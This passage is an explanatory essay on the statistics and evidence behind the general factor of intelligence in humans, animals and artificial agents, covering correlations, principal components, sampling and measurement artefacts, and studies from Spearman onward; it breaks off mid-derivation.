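# Whether evolved populations show a general factor of intelligence, in humans, other animals and artificial agents

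## What it means for abilities to correlate across tasks

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on most others. The general factor of intelligence, usually written *g*, is a statistical summary of this pattern. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, using schoolchildren's marks in seemingly unrelated subjects. Psychologists have found it many times since, but they still disagree about its cause. Biologists have looked for the same pattern in mice, birds and apes. In artificial evolution, a computer repeatedly copies, varies and selects programs or simulated organisms, and one can ask whether those that do well on one task also do well on the rest.

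All of this concerns differences between individuals within a population. But "general intelligence" also commonly means a single mind's ability to handle a wide range of problems, and people often switch from one meaning to the other partway through an argument. The arithmetic behind *g* makes it fairly easy to see where the two meanings differ.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

The raw material is a table with a row for each individual and a column for each task. The computer scientist Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, uses the same table for artificial agents that psychologists use for people. Suppose, as an invented example, that five animals each attempt a maze, a memory test and a detour task (reaching around a barrier for food), with scores out of five:

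| Animal | Maze | Memory | Detour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |

A row describes an animal. Q and R have the same mean, though Q is good at detours and R is hopeless at them. A correlation comes from the columns. To get the one between maze and memory, take each animal's distance from the column average in both tasks (P is 2 below average in the maze and 1 below in memory), multiply the two distances, and add up the products over the five animals. The sum is 8. The largest it could have been, given the spread of scores in the two columns, is 10, so the correlation is 0.8. In general, for tasks $a$ and $b$, with $R_{ia}$ the score of individual $i$ on task $a$ and a bar for the column average,

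$$r_{ab} = \frac{\sum_i (R_{ia}-\bar R_a)(R_{ib}-\bar R_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_{ia}-\bar R_a)^2 \; \sum_i (R_{ib}-\bar R_b)^2}}$$

The correlation lies between −1 and +1. Its square is the share of the variance in one task's scores that a straight-line prediction from the other task explains. A correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in this field, therefore leaves 91% of the variance unexplained. In the table, the correlation is 0.5 between maze and detour and 0.1 between memory and detour.

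Correlations don't show whether a population is good at the tasks, because the formula subtracts each task's average score. Adding a hundred points to every animal's maze score, for example, would leave every correlation unchanged.

With $k$ tasks there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the average correlation is just the mean over them:

$$\bar r = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{a>b} r_{ab}$$

For the five animals it is 0.47. A battery is the set of tasks that every individual attempts. When all or nearly all pairs of tasks in a battery correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*. Hernández-Orallo uses the term more loosely, to mean that the average correlation is positive. This is a weaker finding because ten tasks, for example, make 45 pairs, and the average can be positive even if many of those pairs correlate negatively.

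He also points out that a positive manifold is a property of the tests and the population together, which people often forget when they apply the idea to a new species or to machines. The same battery of tests can show a positive manifold in one population but not in another, and changing who is in the sample can create or remove it.

### The first principal component

Most studies also compress the correlations into a single dimension, usually with principal component analysis. Researchers first rescale every column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that the total variance over $k$ tasks is $k$. They then give each task a weight, with the squared weights adding up to one, and compute a weighted sum of scores for every individual. The first principal component is the weighted sum with the largest possible variance across individuals. That variance is called the first *eigenvalue*,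 and dividing it by $k$ gives the share of the total variance that the component explains. For the five animals, the weights are 0.69 for the maze, 0.60 for memory and 0.41 for the detour. The eigenvalue is 1.99, so the share is 66%.

*Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* gives a typical example of the procedure, in mice. The researchers scored each mouse on how fast it learned each task, computed the correlations between tasks, and extracted the first component. They then gave each mouse a factor score, which is similar to its average standing across the tasks but counts tasks with more weight on the component more heavily. The score is meaningful only as a comparison with the other mice in the sample.

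How large should the share be? There is an exact answer for the simple case in which all $k$ tasks correlate with one another at the same positive $r$. By symmetry the best weights are then equal. The plain sum of the $k$ rescaled scores has a variance of $k$ from the tasks themselves plus $r$ for each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs, and scaling the weights so that their squares add to one divides this by $k$. The first eigenvalue is therefore $1+(k-1)r$, and the share of variance is

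$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k} \;=\; r + \frac{1-r}{k}$$

In the second form, the share is the correlation plus a term that shrinks as the battery grows. With $r = 0.3$, the first component explains 37% of the variance in a battery of ten tasks, 44% with five tasks and 53% with three, even though nothing about the individuals has changed. Even when the tasks are unrelated, with $r = 0$, the component explains 20% of the variance with five tasks and 33% with three.

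So a share from a short battery is not comparable with one from a long battery, though researchers often compare them. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* reports four tasks with wild Western Australian magpies. The first component explained 41.38% of the variance, which the paper likens to published figures of 40% for humans, 41% for laboratory mice, 44% for spotted bowerbirds and 34% for New Zealand robins. It is more informative to solve the formula for the correlation, which gives $r = (ks-1)/(k-1)$, where $s$ is the share and $k$ is the number of tasks. When the correlations are unequal, this value is a ceiling on their average. The ceiling is 0.22 for the magpies, while a human battery of a dozen tasks with a share of 40% could have an average correlation of up to 0.35. The magpie share therefore resembles the human one mostly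 because the magpies had only four tasks. Their three physical tasks all correlated positively with one another, but none of those correlations was statistically significant, and the fourth task, a social one, did not load strongly on the component (a task's *loading* is its correlation with the component).

The evidence from mice looks slightly stronger when analysed the same way. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* summarises experiments in which Matzel and colleagues gave mice five learning tasks and found a first factor that accounted for 38–43% of the variance. If those figures are for a first principal component, the average correlations between tasks were at most 0.22 to 0.29.

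A principal component is not the same as a factor, though papers often use the words interchangeably. Factor analysis splits each score into a part shared between tasks and a part specific to the task, and the general factor accounts for only the shared part. When all correlations between the $k$ tasks equal $r$, the shared part is a fraction $r$ of the total variance. The first principal component accounts for $(1-r)/k$ more because it also includes some task-specific variance.

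The pattern of loadings is also less informative than it seems. If every correlation in a table is positive, a theorem about positive matrices guarantees that all the weights on the first component have the same sign. Finding that all tasks load positively on one component therefore adds no evidence beyond the positive manifold itself. Researchers separately dispute what the manifold is evidence for. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state one side in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that reducing the data to fewer dimensions can give spurious results when done badly, and they analyse the pairwise correlations directly. That seems the better approach, given the dependence on battery length.

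### What chance produces

The formula assumes an unlimited sample, but animal studies often have a few dozen individuals or fewer, and correlations in small samples vary by chance. If two tasks are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of 25 individuals will typically be about 0.2 above or below zero. Principal component analysis chooses its weights to fit the sample, including its chance correlations, so the first component always comes out larger than it should.

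The size of the effect is easy to simulate. The University of Geneva's *How many components in PCA?* (2024), a newsletter by the statistician Ben Meuleman, tabulates the average first eigenvalue over 1,000 tables of random noise. With 25 cases and five variables, it is 1.60, so the first component explains 32% of the variance on average, compared with the 20% given by the formula for unrelated tasks. The eigenvalue falls to 1.28 with 100 cases and 1.09 with 1,000, still slightly above the theoretical value of 1.

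*Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) sets out a result from random matrix theory that applies to large tables. With $n$ individuals and $k$ unrelated variables of equal variance, the largest eigenvalue settles near $(1+\sqrt{k/n})^2$. For 50 variables and 1,000 cases this gives 1.50, compared with 1.46 in the Geneva simulation. The inflation of the eigenvalue depends on the ratio of tasks to individuals, so adding tasks without adding animals makes it worse.

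*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes a common convention under which a single factor is called *g* if every task loads positively on it and it explains more than 30% of the variance. A typical table of random data for 25 animals and five tasks meets the 30% condition. With three tasks, every data set meets it, because the three eigenvalues add up to three, so the largest must be at least one and explain at least a third of the variance. It is mainly the sign condition that excludes random data. In such data each task's loading is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all the signs agree one time in sixteen with five tasks, one in eight with four and one in four with three. A quarter of random three-task data sets would therefore meet both conditions. Many studies check more than this, but the convention alone is a weak test.

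Kaiser's rule, which is older, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. It performs badly for the same reason. In the University of Geneva newsletter's tables of random noise, the correct number of components was zero, but the average number with eigenvalues above 1 ranged from 2 to 24, depending on the size of the table.

The psychologist John Horn proposed the standard remedy, parallel analysis, in 1965. It replaces the fixed threshold with one suited to the table being analysed. In the version Dobriban and Owen describe, the analyst shuffles each column of the real score table separately. Each task keeps its scores, but they now belong to random individuals, so any remaining correlation between tasks is due to chance. The analyst computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, repeats this many times, and checks whether the real first eigenvalue exceeds most of the shuffled first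 eigenvalues. If it does, the analyst keeps the first component and compares the second real eigenvalue with the shuffled second eigenvalues, continuing until a component fails. Horn compared the real value with the mean of the random ones. Analysts now tend to use the 95th percentile, which is stricter and retains a component from a table of pure noise about one time in twenty.

Parallel analysis has performed well in comparisons with rival methods, and Dobriban and Owen report that when it errs, it mostly keeps too many components. But it can also miss real factors, which matters for *g*. Shuffling mixes the variance of a very strong first factor in with the noise. This raises the thresholds for all the later factors, so smaller but real ones can fail the test. Dobriban and Owen call this *shadowing*, and they give students' overall ability in educational tests as an example of a factor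 large enough to cause it. Parallel analysis is therefore fairly good at ruling out a false first factor, but less reliable for showing that there is only one factor.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) treats language models as the individuals and benchmarks as the tasks. In a battery of six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough to keep the component under Kaiser's rule. But the component failed a stricter test, because 1.49 is below 1.92, the 95th percentile for second eigenvalues across 10,000 shuffles of the data. An eigenvalue of 1.92 is nearly a third of all the variance in six tasks. Chance can produce a second component that large when the data cover few models, so failing the test is only weak evidence that a second factor is absent.

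Parallel analysis also detects only that tasks are related, not whether their correlations are positive. A battery with two groups of tasks, correlated positively within each group and negatively between them, can pass as easily as one with a positive manifold. Anyone looking for a general factor still has to check the signs of the correlations.

### Noise in the scores

Sampling error pushes the first component up. Measurement noise pushes correlations down, and in animal work it can push them down a long way.

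The *reliability* of a task is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects stable differences between individuals. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part and random noise, and the noise in one task has nothing to do with the noise in another. The noise then contributes nothing, on average, to the top line of the correlation formula, since its products cancel out. It does inflate the spread of each column, and the spread sits in the bottom line. Working this through gives

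$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_a \times \text{reliability}_b}$$

If two abilities truly correlate at 0.6 and each is measured with a task of reliability 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. In a battery of five such tasks, the first principal component would explain 34% of the variance, compared with 68% if measurement were perfect. A researcher could reasonably conclude from those data that there was hardly any general factor.

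Unreliable tasks correlate weakly even when they measure the same ability. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of tests that require an animal to hold back an impulsive response, reports that the common tasks tend to have poor repeatability, meaning that the same animal often performs differently when retested. The review offers this as one explanation for the null or weak correlations found in research on inhibitory control. By contrast, *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* reports repeated testing of great apes on five tasks, most of which separated individuals reliably, though a further task on switching between rules gave neither stable nor reliable results.

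More testing makes scores more reliable. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which tested more than 250 people on a battery of tasks over several days, shows that reliability rises with the number of trials and adds that trait-like stability may require more than one session. In classical test theory, a formula due to Spearman and William Brown gives the size of the gain. Lengthening a task $m$ times turns a reliability of $\rho$ into $m\rho/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. Four times as many trials would raise a reliability of 0.3 to 0.63, and the observed correlation in the example from 0.18 to 0.38.

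Researchers can skip the extra trials and divide the noise out afterwards. The division is valid (0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6), but it also multiplies the sampling error. With 50 animals, an observed correlation of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.14. The correction raises that to 0.46, which makes the data compatible with anything from a modest negative correlation to a perfect positive one.

The formula also assumes that noise is independent across tasks, which is not always true. *Individual differences in sociocognitive traits in semi‐free‐ranging rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* lists motivation, hunger and reactions to novelty among the temporary influences on an animal's test performance. If a monkey happens to be hungry on the morning it does three food-rewarded tasks, its hunger shifts all three scores in the same direction. This raises the correlations between the tasks for a reason unrelated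 to cognition.

### Correlation and breadth

*Breadth* is the range of tasks that one individual can do, and it does not depend on the rest of the population. It has little to do with correlation, as three imagined populations show. Each population has four agents, and each agent attempts four tasks, scored out of ten.

| Population | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Breadth of each agent | Average correlation |
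|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical generalists | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | Great | None (no variance) |
| Wall-following robots | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | Four kinds of maze, nothing else | +1 |
| Specialists | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 9, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 9, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 9 | One task | −0.33 |

The identical generalists can do every task in the battery, and suppose they can do a thousand others. Their scores still do not vary, so the numerator and denominator of the correlation formula are both zero and the correlation is undefined. With a little measurement noise, it would be near zero. Scores also fail to vary when a test is so easy that everyone scores at the ceiling, even if the members of the population differ in ability. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* therefore lists a suitable level of difficulty, with neither ceiling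 nor floor effects, among the requirements for a task to detect individual variation.

Next, the robots. They all run the same fixed program, which follows the left-hand wall, and they differ only in the quality of their sensors. A robot with good sensors does well in every maze and a robot with bad ones does badly in every maze. The correlation is perfect, a single factor explains all the variance, and it is even a genuine common cause. Yet none of these machines can do anything except follow walls. (Had the battery included arithmetic, all of them would have scored zero, and that column would have had no variance to correlate with anything.)

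Each specialist does one task well and the other three badly, so every pair of tasks correlates negatively. The average correlation of −0.33 is the lowest that four tasks allow. With $k$ tasks, the variance of the summed scores is $k + k(k-1)\bar r$, which cannot be negative, so the average correlation $\bar r$ cannot fall below $-1/(k-1)$. For ten tasks this lower limit is −0.11, while the upper limit remains 1. An average correlation slightly below zero in a long battery may therefore reflect complete specialisation. The first component among the four specialists explains 33% of the variance, enough to meet the 30% convention, but its weights have mixed signs.

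These results are sensitive to which agents are included, as Hernández-Orallo's remark about tests and populations would suggest. If we add two agents to the four specialists, one scoring 9 on every task and the other scoring 1, every correlation rises from −0.33 to +0.25. The battery now has a positive manifold, although four of the six agents are still pure specialists.

Hernández-Orallo similarly separates the individual and population senses of generality. In his individual sense, an agent is general if it has similar success across a wide range of tasks, so an agent that fails at everything is as general as one that succeeds at everything. This describes evenness, whereas breadth as defined above also requires the agent to succeed. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the same distinction and states that the *g* factor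 is a feature of a population sample and does not measure the generality of any agent. Researchers have built separate measures of an agent's generality.

The processes that give minds a broad range of abilities may also tend to make those abilities vary together. This is an empirical claim about how particular minds come about, and correlations between scores cannot establish it, however strong they are.

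### Inheritance, selection and one generation of a genetic algorithm

A score table describes a population at one moment, but evolution changes the population over time. *Inheritance* means that offspring resemble their parents because they carry copies of their parents' genes. *Variation* means that individuals differ. Copying errors create new differences (mutation), and sexual reproduction shuffles existing ones into new combinations (recombination). *Selection* occurs when individuals with certain traits leave more offspring than others, and an individual's *fitness* is its expected number of offspring. Inherited traits that raise fitness become more common over the generations, whether or not anyone intends it.

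How fast a trait evolves under selection depends on its *heritability*, the share of its variance across the population that comes from inherited differences. With a heritability of 0.3, parents who score ten points above the population average will have offspring who average about three points above it. According to the rhesus monkey study, stable differences between individuals set the upper limit on heritability, and natural selection can act on a trait only if it is heritable. Scores from a task with a reliability of 0.3 therefore cannot show a heritability above 0.3, even if the ability behind them is almost entirely inherited.

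A genetic algorithm is a simple form of artificial evolution. For example, it might start with 100 simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network. Each robot's genome is a list of 50 numbers that set the strengths of its network's connections. These numbers are random at first, so nearly all the robots are useless.

In each generation, the program tests every robot and converts its performance into a single number, its fitness. In biology fitness is whatever leads to offspring, but here the experimenter writes the rule, which could be the score in one maze or the total over ten different tasks. A common method of selection is to draw two robots at random, copy the genome of the fitter one, and repeat this 100 times. On average, the best robot's genome is copied about twice, a middling one's about once, and the worst one's almost never. The program then pairs up the copies, swaps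 stretches of numbers between partners (recombination), and adds small random amounts to a few of the numbers (mutation). The 100 new genomes replace the old ones, and the cycle begins again.

The correlations between task scores depend on when in such a run they are measured, because selection uses up the variation it works on. Without mutation and recombination, the best genome in the example would go from one copy in a hundred to almost the whole population in about ten generations, unless it was lost by chance at the start. If that genome encoded a generalist, the population would consist of identical generalists, with no correlation to measure. Mutation and recombination normally keep the population from becoming completely uniform. The differences that remain in a well-adapted population come largely from recent mutations, most of them harmful, and the correlation between tasks depends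 on whether a typical mutation harms performance on all tasks or just one.

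## How strongly abilities correlate in humans

Most later evidence on human abilities comes from repeating Spearman's 1904 work on larger samples. He tested 123 people and most closely examined the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire. They came to his house one at a time and judged which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. He wanted the simplest mental acts he could find, so that nobody could say a task measured several things. To assess the children's intelligence, he used their teachers' ranking of cleverness at school and two rankings of common sense outside school from the two oldest children.

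Correlating each of the three senses with each of the three rankings gives nine correlations. All were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38. Spearman gave the average a probable error of 0.02, meaning that half of all samples would fall within that margin. This is far too small. With 24 children, a single correlation of 0.38 has a probable error of about 0.12, and averaging nine would reduce that only to 0.04, even if each came from a separate group of children.

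Spearman then corrected for measurement noise by treating the three senses as rough measures of one "general discrimination" and the three rankings as rough measures of one "general intelligence". The senses correlated with one another at 0.25 on average, and the rankings at 0.55. Dividing 0.38 by $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.55}$ gives slightly more than 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. A second method gave slightly less than 1. Spearman averaged the two results and concluded that discrimination and intelligence share exactly the same common element. But the result depends heavily on the 0.25. If the senses had correlated at 0.35, which could easily happen by chance in so small a group, the first method would have given 0.87.

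His better-known data come from a preparatory school for boys. He had examination rankings in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, a ranking for musical talent, and results from a pitch test. For the pitch test, he counted only the 22 boys who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
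| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The correlations average 0.61, but Spearman was more struck that they shrink, almost without exception, from left to right and from top to bottom of the table. A single common factor would produce this pattern, because the correlation between two tasks would equal the product of their loadings on the factor. Any four tasks can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same number each time, because each product contains the same four loadings. For the four school subjects, the products are 0.53 (0.83 × 0.64), 0.52 (0.78 × 0.67) and 0.47 (0.70 × 0.67), which are fairly close.

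Spearman inferred that dissimilar abilities correlate only because they all draw on one common function "(or group of functions)", a qualification that descriptions of his theory often omit. His own data contained an exception, in which the element common to two Latin exercises correlated at only 0.86, after correction, with the element common to two French ones. He estimated that about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to its language.

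### Inside a modern battery

An average of 0.61 is high by later standards. The revised Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, an edition of one of the most widely used intelligence tests, has eleven subtests and therefore 55 pairs. In a Scottish sample, all 55 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.14 to 0.72 with an average of 0.42. That average implies that the first principal component accounts for at least 47% of the variance.

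A few of the pairs show where a single factor fits and where it doesn't. The last column gives the correlation the general factor alone would predict, which is the product of the two loadings.

| Pair of subtests | Observed | From *g* alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and general information | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Block design and object assembly | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Digit span and arithmetic | 0.47 | 0.38 |
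| Vocabulary and block design | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Digit symbol and general information | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Digit span and object assembly | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Block design (copying a pattern with coloured blocks) and object assembly (a kind of jigsaw) correlate much more strongly than *g* predicts, presumably because both require spatial skill. Object assembly and digit span (repeating a string of numbers) have the weakest correlation. Noise can't explain a value that low, because even if both subtests had a reliability of only 0.7, which would be poor for a published test, the true correlation would be just 0.20. Digit symbol, a speed test in which people copy symbols that stand for numbers, also correlates weakly with several subtests. Of the 55 correlations, nine are below 0.30, and six of those involve digit symbol.

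Some abilities that intelligence batteries usually leave out show weaker correlations, and face recognition is the standard example. Wilmer and colleagues (2010), in *Human face recognition ability is specific and highly heritable*, found that memory for faces correlated at 0.26 with memory for abstract art and at 0.17 with memory for pairs of words. The face test was not especially noisy, since identical twins' scores on it correlated at 0.70 and its reliability must be at least about that high. Gignac and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term memory for faces relates to general intelligence moderately*, compared face memory with a general factor instead of single memory tests and found a moderate relation. Face recognition is therefore probably at the edge of the positive manifold, though IQ alone predicts memory for faces poorly.

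### Carroll's three levels

By the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists knew that tests form clusters, as the Wechsler subtests do, and that Spearman's single factor could not explain these clusters. They proposed anything from two broad abilities to 150 narrow ones. In *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), the American psychologist John Carroll tried to reconcile these proposals by reanalysing more than 460 data sets from over seventy years of research with the same procedure.

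Factor analysis of a large battery of tests usually gives several factors, each of which summarises a cluster of similar tests. People's scores on these factors also correlate, so the analyst can factor-analyse the factors in turn. Repeating this step gives a hierarchy. Carroll ended up with three levels, which he called strata. The lowest consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span or spelling. The middle has eight broad abilities: fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge (what people have learned through language and schooling), memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, the retrieval of ideas, and two kinds of speed. The top level is a single general factor.

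Most researchers now accept some version of this hierarchy, but its middle level is less well established than textbooks suggest. Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, reanalysed some of Carroll's data with newer methods and found that in most cases he had probably extracted too many broad abilities. Almost none of the broad factors added much information beyond the general factor. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) instead criticise Carroll for not testing rival models against one another. They prefer a middle level made up of verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities.

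There is also some doubt about whether the top level adds anything. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, fitted three models to 46 tests from the Woodcock–Johnson battery. The first put a general factor above nine broad abilities, and the second gave the general factor a direct effect on every test. The third had no general factor and let the nine abilities correlate. The models fitted almost equally well, with values of 0.067, 0.063 and 0.066 on a common measure of misfit, where lower is better. Good fit is therefore a poor reason for believing in *g* as a thing in itself. This isn't evidence against the positive manifold, since the third model contains the same positive correlations but doesn't summarise them with a general factor.

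### Whether different batteries give the same general factor

If *g* were only an average of whatever tests a psychologist chose, different batteries of tests could yield different general factors. John Horn and Raymond Cattell, who developed the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence, expected this. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested the prediction in *Just one g*. They studied 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and the twins' spouses and relatives, who took 42 tests over a week of assessments. The tests came from three batteries designed by different groups of psychologists. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately and estimated the correlations between the three factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

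These are correlations between factors, with noise and test-specific variance removed, so they are higher than any correlation between actual scores. The calculation resembles Spearman's. Suppose two tests from the same battery correlate at 0.4 on average, ignoring the extra similarity between tests in the same cluster. The general factors then correlate at 1 if tests from different batteries also correlate at 0.4, and at 0.5 if they correlate at only 0.2. A value of 0.99 therefore means that, apart from the similarity within clusters, tests from different batteries correlate almost as strongly as tests from the same battery.

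This finding is limited because the batteries were all broad and shared some content, since each had at least one vocabulary test. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the analysis with five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. These tests emphasized perception and dexterity and included little verbal material. Most correlations between the batteries' general factors were 0.95 or higher. The exceptions all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar reasoning tasks, and the lowest was 0.77. A narrow battery therefore yields a somewhat different general factor, which matters for animal studies that use only three or four tasks.

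The near-perfect correlations also do not show how much of the variance in each test *g* explains. In the 2004 data, the loadings ran from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree, which means *g* explained between 10% and 72% of the variance in a test. Johnson and colleagues suggest that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and they warn against treating the rest as noise, because parts of it correlate from one battery to another. A model with general factors but no broad abilities fitted much worse than one with both (a misfit of 0.104, compared with 0.069). Memory was the outlier among the broad abilities, with a loading on *g* of about 0.5 in both of the batteries that had a separate memory factor, while numerical reasoning had a loading of 0.98.

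The three vocabulary tests all had loadings above 0.80 here, while Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles with a reputation as the purest measure of *g*, had a loading of 0.67. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than “just 1 g”?*, call this a paradox, because the order reverses at the level of broad abilities, where fluid reasoning is often indistinguishable from *g*.

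A vocabulary test can have a higher loading on *g* than a puzzle test, even if fluid reasoning has a higher loading on *g* than knowledge does. In a hierarchy, a test's loading on *g* is its loading on its broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on *g*. Suppose fluid reasoning loads 1.0 on *g* but a typical puzzle test loads only 0.65 on fluid reasoning, while knowledge loads 0.85 on *g* and vocabulary loads 0.95 on knowledge. The puzzle test then loads 0.65 on *g*, and vocabulary loads 0.81. Sarraf and colleagues propose two separate general factors with different evolutionary histories, but this theory about causes is much more speculative than the pattern in the loadings.

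### Samples outside the West

Most of these data come from Europe and North America, where children sit tests throughout their schooling, and that experience might produce the positive manifold. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, searched for existing data from non-Western, non-industrialised countries and found 97 usable samples, with 52,340 people. They ran the same exploratory factor analysis on each sample, using two modern methods to decide how many factors to keep. A single factor emerged in 71 samples (73%). In 23 of the other 26, the analysis gave several factors, which a second factor analysis reduced to one. The first factor explained an average of 45.9% of the variance (standard deviation 12.9 percentage points), which is similar to Western figures.

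Warne told Utah Valley University that he and his co-author had looked for places where a culture-specific trait would be least likely to appear. The uniformity of the results astonished them, according to Alex Fradera's summary for the British Psychological Society.

The 71 samples that gave one factor in the first analysis are stronger evidence than the 23 that gave one only in the second. When the first analysis gives only two or three factors, the second can hardly produce more than one, so some of those 23 results may have been nearly automatic. Finding one factor in each of two countries also doesn't establish that it is the same factor, or that scores from the two are comparable. But if formal Western schooling were the main source of the positive manifold, many of these samples should have lacked it, and at most three of them did.

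### Whether test-makers built the correlation in

Psychologists have often chosen tests that correlate with existing ones. A new subtest that correlates with nothing else in the battery looks like a bad subtest, and the publisher drops it. After decades of this, the positive manifold among published tests might reflect little more than how the tests were selected.

Researchers do exclude some tests because they judge them not directly relevant to cognitive ability. Johnson and colleagues, for example, removed a test of aesthetic judgment for this reason. The decision is defensible, but similar decisions across the field would raise the average correlation. The low correlations for face recognition suggest that a less selective set of tests would lower it.

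Test selection less easily explains why the correlations are positive at all. Spearman chose tests of tone, brightness and weight discrimination because they were simple, and there were not yet any intelligence batteries for them to fit. Later, some psychologists had strong reasons to find abilities that did *not* correlate. Louis Thurstone set out in the 1930s to show that the mind has several independent primary abilities, but he eventually had to allow his factors to correlate. J. P. Guilford proposed 150 distinct abilities. If uncorrelated or negatively correlated mental tests were common, these psychologists should have found many.

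Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment by Robert Thorndike (1987), who made six batteries of eight tests each from a pool of aptitude tests for military recruits. He inserted 17 further tests, one at a time, into each battery and recorded their loadings on the general factor, *g*. The loadings correlated between batteries at 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83, so a test with a high loading in one battery usually had a high loading in the others. How strongly a test relates to *g* therefore depends mostly on the test itself, though at the lower end of that range the surrounding battery had a considerable effect. Thorndike's tests were all vocational aptitude tests, so the experiment can't show what would happen with a wholly different kind of task.

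The objection therefore weakens any particular estimate of how strongly abilities correlate, such as 0.42 or 47%, much more than it weakens the case that the positive manifold exists. Human test batteries probably overstate the correlation between a random pair of mental abilities, but nobody can say by exactly how much, because there is no complete list of mental abilities to sample from.

### Weaker correlations among the more able

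Spearman (1927) reported in *The Abilities of Man* that test scores correlated more strongly in a group of children whom schools had classified as mentally deficient (mean correlation 0.78) than in a group of ordinary children (0.47). One test predicted about 61% of the variance in another in the first group and 22% in the second. He called this the law of diminishing returns, by analogy with economics, because he held that the more general ability a person has, the less a further increase adds to any particular skill.

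But a difference in spread between the groups could produce the same figures. Write each score as a loading $\lambda$ times general ability, plus a part specific to the test. If general ability has variance $\sigma^2$ in a group and the specific part has variance $\psi$, the correlation between two such tests is

$$r = \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{\lambda^2\sigma^2+\psi}$$

Suppose instead that the tests stay the same and only $\sigma^2$ changes. A correlation of 0.47 requires $\lambda^2\sigma^2/\psi$ to be 0.89, and a correlation of 0.78 requires it to be 3.55, four times as much. Doubling the standard deviation of general ability quadruples $\sigma^2$, so if the standard deviation were twice as large in the less able group, the correlation would rise from 0.47 to 0.78, even though a given increase in general ability would raise everyone's scores equally.

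Tests that are too easy for able people can also create the effect, because those people's scores bunch at the ceiling. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns: A statistical artifact?*, showed that such skewed score distributions can make the law appear to hold when it doesn't. Tests with too many hard items would bias the result in the opposite direction.

Newer studies try to avoid splitting a sample into able and less able groups. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) let the loadings change gradually with general ability in a large, nationally representative American sample, and found that they were lower at higher levels of ability. A meta-analysis by Blum and Holling (2017) also supports the law. The effect is therefore probably real, but Spearman's two figures are an unreliable measure of its size, because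 they mix any true change in the loadings with any difference in spread between his two groups.

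## Whether a general factor explains why human abilities correlate

Many psychologists believe that *g* summarises the correlations between human abilities and also corresponds to something inside people that causes them. The causal claim needs its own evidence. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between a summary and a cause with thermometers and economic indices. If several mediocre thermometers hang in each of many places, their readings correlate across places, and a factor analysis of the readings recovers the temperature, which causes them. A company's score on an economic index also summarises many measurements, but the score doesn't cause the company's success.

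Almost nobody disputes *g* as an index that summarizes performance across mental tests. The disagreement is over whether *g* is also a real property that causes abilities to correlate. Only the first explanation below treats it as one, but all of them can produce a positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among scores on different tests.

### A common cause

Spearman's school marks roughly followed the rule that two tests correlate at the product of their loadings. The rule follows if each score is $\lambda_a g + e_a$, with scores and *g* rescaled to a variance of one and the specific parts $e$ unrelated to *g* and to one another. When we multiply two scores and average over people, every term containing an $e$ vanishes, and what remains is

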